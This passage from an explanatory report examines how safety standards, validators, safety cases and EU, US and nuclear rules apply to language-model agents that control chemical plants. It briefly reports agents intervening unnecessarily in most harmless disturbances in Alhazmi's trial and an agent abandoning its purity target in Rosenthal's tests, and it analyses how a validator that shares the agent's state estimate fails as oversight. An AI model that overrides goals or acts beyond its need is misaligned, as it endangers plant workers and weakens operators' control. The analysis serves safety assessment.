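In most designs the agent cannot touch the safety instrumented system, so it may seem to need no safety assessment at all. However, it can change how often that system has to work. The expected frequency of a hazardous event is

demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

If the column's pressure reaches the trip limit once in ten years and the steam shut-off has a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, the hazardous event should happen about once in 2,000 years. If an agent's mistakes drove the pressure to the limit once in two years, the event would happen about once in 400 years with the same shut-off. A site with a target of once in 1,000 years would then have to reduce the shut-off's probability of failure to 0.002 or restrict the agent.

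An agent that prevented upsets would make hazardous events rarer, but IEC 61511 limits how much of that reduction a site may assume in advance. The site's engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If an assessor treated the agent as part of that system, the same limit would apply to it.

The agent may also move the plant outside the conditions the protection was designed for. At a higher feed rate, for example, the pressure might rise faster after a pump trip, leaving the steam valve less time to close. The site should therefore repeat its hazard analysis for every setpoint range the agent may use.

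### An agent that counts as protection

The requirements are much stricter if the site wants to claim credit for the agent, for example by letting it replace the operator's response to the high-pressure alarm. To earn credit for a tenfold reduction in risk, the agent, its software, its network connection and the equipment it uses would together have to fail no more than one time in ten. Claude Sonnet 5 had no failures in Alhazmi's 15 safety-critical episodes, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent, even if the episodes are generously assumed to be independent.

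The agent would also need to be independent of whatever caused the upset. If a faulty flow meter gave the reflux loop a wrong reading and the agent used the same meter, the site could not count the agent as a separate layer of protection. The site also could not count both the agent and the operator if they relied on the same alarm.

If the agent were credited with reducing risk by a factor of more than 10, it would become part of a safety function with a safety integrity level (SIL), and its developers would have to meet the software requirements of IEC 61508. The current edition, from 2010, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its design techniques and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. A developer who used it anyway would have to justify the choice to the assessor.

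### Why language models fit these methods badly

The first difficulty is specifying what the software must do. The draft scope of BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the software part of the new edition, requires developers to specify each software safety function. A language model has no complete specification of this kind because its behaviour comes from training data. An engineer can write "start pump B only if the drum is at least 20 per cent full" in the prompt, but cannot identify the part of the model that carries out the instruction.

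ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, describes further problems with learned models in general. India adopted the full text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Training a model on new examples to reduce one risk can weaken its handling of another, whereas developers of ordinary software can usually add a safeguard for one risk and test it separately. Testing is also less efficient because the structure of most learned models doesn't match the structure of the problem. In ordinary software the two roughly match, which helps testers choose cases that cover both.

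An agent's output varies partly because providers usually build in some randomness. A site that runs its own model can switch most of it off, and the same prompt should then produce nearly the same answer each time. But the prompt will seldom be exactly the same in two upsets, and nobody can be sure that the agent will take the same action at a drum level of 41 per cent as at 40 per cent.

Each model update may change behaviour that the site has already tested. The current software standard sets requirements for any organisation that modifies safety-related software (IEC, 2010), but the provider of a general-purpose model does not assess how each new version would affect one company's distillation column. Storing the model on site prevents unannounced changes, but the model still lacks a complete specification.

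### What the new standards would allow

TR 5469 classifies AI by how it is used and by how well existing safety methods can deal with it. The uses range from A to D:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety system, with automatic decisions | A model decides when to shut off the steam |
| A2 | Inside a safety system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the safety system's sensors |
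| B1 and B2 | Used only while people develop the safety system | A model helps to write or test the shut-off program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent changes setpoints, so the pressure reaches its limit more or less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model writes reports from a copy of the plant data |

The technical report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. An agent that controls the plant but leaves the safety instrumented system untouched therefore belongs at level C, not D. An agent that only advises the operator may belong there too, since bad advice can also lead to a trip.

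The second part of the classification sorts technology into three classes. Existing standards can deal with class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. According to the technical report, no adequate methods were known in 2024 for class III at any level from A to C. Parts of the same system can fall into different classes. The report puts deep-learning models, which include language models, in class II or III, while the software libraries that run them may be class I. A validator that compares setpoints with fixed limits could also be class I.

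A technical report only gives information, so nobody can comply with it. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, still in development, will set requirements. According to the proposal published by BSI, the series is needed because existing general safety standards do not fully address AI, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the first part will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Companies will have to use it together with the existing standards.

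The series appears to be unfinished. The latest step recorded in ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, the catalogue entry for the part containing worked examples, is the close of comments on a committee draft in April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 is further along. DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* shows that the final draft of the software part was registered in June, and Genorma lists the general part as still in development, with 13 November as the close of voting. The draft scope of the software part refers to the three technology classes and clearly covers class I, but the published wording is unclear on whether it covers classes II and III.

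Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the automation supplier Pepperl+Fuchs, belongs to a group working on these rules. In a mailing-list message titled *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) wrote that anyone who had to defend using AI in a safety role today would be asked why they took the risk, but that some day people might have to explain why they had not used it. He also reported that some people want light regulation for risk reduction below SIL 1, which would cover an agent with a credit of less than 10. He would still ask the agent's developers for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works.

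### Safety cases and certified validators

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It can include evidence that does not fit a standard's list of methods. Britain has required safety cases for offshore platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire.

The main claim of a safety case for an agent on the column might be that the agent does not raise the frequency of overpressure above the site's target. The safety case would need evidence that the agent can change only four setpoints, that no permitted combination of them defeats the steam shut-off, and that operators can disconnect the agent at any time. This approach suits an agent with narrow authority, because much of the evidence concerns ordinary equipment and not the model. Its weakness is that people may write the safety case to justify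 a decision they have already made. An official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case had failed in this way and had missed serious design faults.

Another proposal is to certify only the validator and not the model. The validator can be a short conventional program with a complete specification, and the site can replace the model without changing the validator. A validator that simulates an action would be much harder to certify than one that checks only permissions and evidence, because an assessor would also need confidence in how the simulation behaves, including during faults that nobody has identified.

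The validator in the Tennessee Eastman trial would probably not meet the process industry's definition of an independent protection layer, although Alhazmi calls it one. The agent tested its ideas on the same simulation that the validator used to check them, and both relied on the same estimate of the plant's state. An error in that estimate could lead the agent to propose a harmful action and the validator to accept it.

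A certified validator could help to limit how often an agent causes a trip, by preventing it from setting the drum level to 140 per cent or starting pump B without a confirmed suction valve. But it could not show that the agent will start pump B when it is needed, so a site that wants credit for the agent's response still has to show that the model responds correctly.

No one appears to have publicly announced a safety certificate for a language-model agent that controls a process plant. Companies do not have to publish certificates, so one may still exist. A certificate for the control system an agent runs on, or for its cybersecurity, would not cover the agent's decisions.

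### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and that it can invent information. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

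The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Owners who use AI should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should log the agent's actions under an identity not shared with any person or other machine. They should also know the ratio of its false alarms to real events. If a plant had 100 harmless disturbances for each dangerous one, an agent that intervened in 70 per cent of the harmless ones, as the models in Alhazmi's trial did, would make 70 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

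The agencies favour sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. This would also restrict many agents. A cloud model that only advises operators can work this way, but one that changes setpoints needs a route into the control network.

The guidance is voluntary and mostly concerns cybersecurity. The agencies present no test results to support their judgement about language models. They also say that current international AI standards are written mainly for office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that industry requires.

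### Where Alhazmi and the agencies disagree

Alhazmi concludes that the Tennessee Eastman results contradict the common objection that language models behave too randomly to be trusted with a dangerous process, whether they work inside its control loops or above them. Alhazmi was replying to other researchers, not to CISA and its partner agencies, and the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety, so their strongest warning applies most clearly to functions such as the steam shut-off. Alhazmi's agent worked below the safety instrumented system and left it in place, and Alhazmi makes no claim about its integrity level.

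The agencies and Alhazmi disagree mainly about the layer between the control loops and the safety instrumented system. Alhazmi's agent diagnosed faults and changed the plant for up to 48 simulated hours without anyone's approval, which Alhazmi presents as a success. The agencies would limit this kind of control. They also doubt that AI is reliable enough for critical decisions, whereas Alhazmi thinks a model can be relied on if software restricts and checks its actions.

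The agencies' advice is the safer default for a working plant until someone has tested a model that must choose from a short list on real faults. Alhazmi does have measurements, but they come from 39 simulated episodes on one process, and a simple rule table also kept the plant within limits. That is too little evidence to show that a person is unnecessary. However, the agencies do not distinguish between this kind of model and a chatbot with free access to the controls.

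### European law

The EU AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that protects a gas network or a power station could fall into this category, but an ordinary chemical plant is not on the list. AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product that other EU laws already require an outside body to assess. Pressure equipment is one example, so AI in the column's overpressure protection might qualify.

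It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent that only adjusts setpoints. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A company could argue that the safety instrumented system prevents any danger, but a regulator could reply that the agent makes a failure of that system more likely to cause harm.

The rules for high-risk systems require risk management, technical documentation, event logs and human oversight, and also cover accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider of an infrastructure system can normally assess its own compliance, so an outside body may not have certified an agent classed as high-risk. A substantial modification, which could include a new model version, requires a new assessment.

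None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to begin in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The EU Machinery Regulation is due to apply sooner, on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That wording clearly includes a component that keeps learning in use, but it is uncertain whether it includes a language model that no longer changes after training. The regulation covers machines, such as the column's pumps, but not the whole chemical process. For major-hazard sites, the older Seveso III Directive matters more in daily work, because it already requires operators to control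 changes to their plants and procedures.

### Management of change in the United States

US law has no special approval process for AI agents in chemical plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard, in force since 1992, applies to sites with large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires written procedures for start-up, normal operation, emergencies and shutdown, which the employer must certify every year as current and accurate. The procedures must also state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. An agent could advise on a shutdown or start one, but a site could not simply replace those operators with an agent.

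The standard's rules on management of change apply whenever a site alters its process technology, equipment or procedures. Before making the change, the site has to record the technical basis for it, consider its effect on safety, update the procedures and obtain authorisation. The site also has to train the affected staff before they run the changed process. Adding an agent that alters setpoints would almost certainly count as such a change.

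Later model updates should count as changes too. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump motor with the same ratings. A new version of a language model can hardly qualify, because there is no complete specification to compare it with. The same reasoning applies to prompt edits. In Rosenthal's distillation tests, one added line stopped an agent from abandoning its purity target.

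If the agent reads the procedure, even an ordinary revision of the text is a software change. Suppose an engineer rewrites step 5 to say that the reflux should recover "promptly" instead of "within two minutes". An experienced operator would probably still wait two minutes, but the agent might cut the steam after 30 seconds. The site should therefore test the agent on the new wording before releasing the revision.

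If the agent uses a cloud model, the site's contract should fix the model version and require the provider to give notice before withdrawing it. If the provider withdraws that version before the site has tested a replacement, the site should disconnect the agent and let the crew run the plant, which is possible only if the site has kept enough trained operators.

### Nuclear power

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has stricter rules. At existing power reactors, only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may manipulate controls that directly affect the reactor's power. The NRC allows automatic systems as part of a design it has reviewed. A plant owner who wanted to add an agent would have to check whether the change needs the NRC's prior approval. It does if, for example, the agent could make important safety equipment malfunction with a result that nobody had previously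 evaluated. This would be very hard to rule out for a language model.

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of autonomy. At the first two, a machine helps a person decide. At the third, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it acts without human intervention. The NRC expects to examine systems more closely as autonomy increases, but the plan does not authorise any of them.

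The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 framework for advanced reactors, proposed in 2024, relaxes some licensing and staffing requirements for reactors that can stay safe without human action, for example because they cool themselves after a shutdown. The owner has to demonstrate this from the reactor's design, so using a more capable AI agent would not qualify a reactor that still depends on someone making the right decision.
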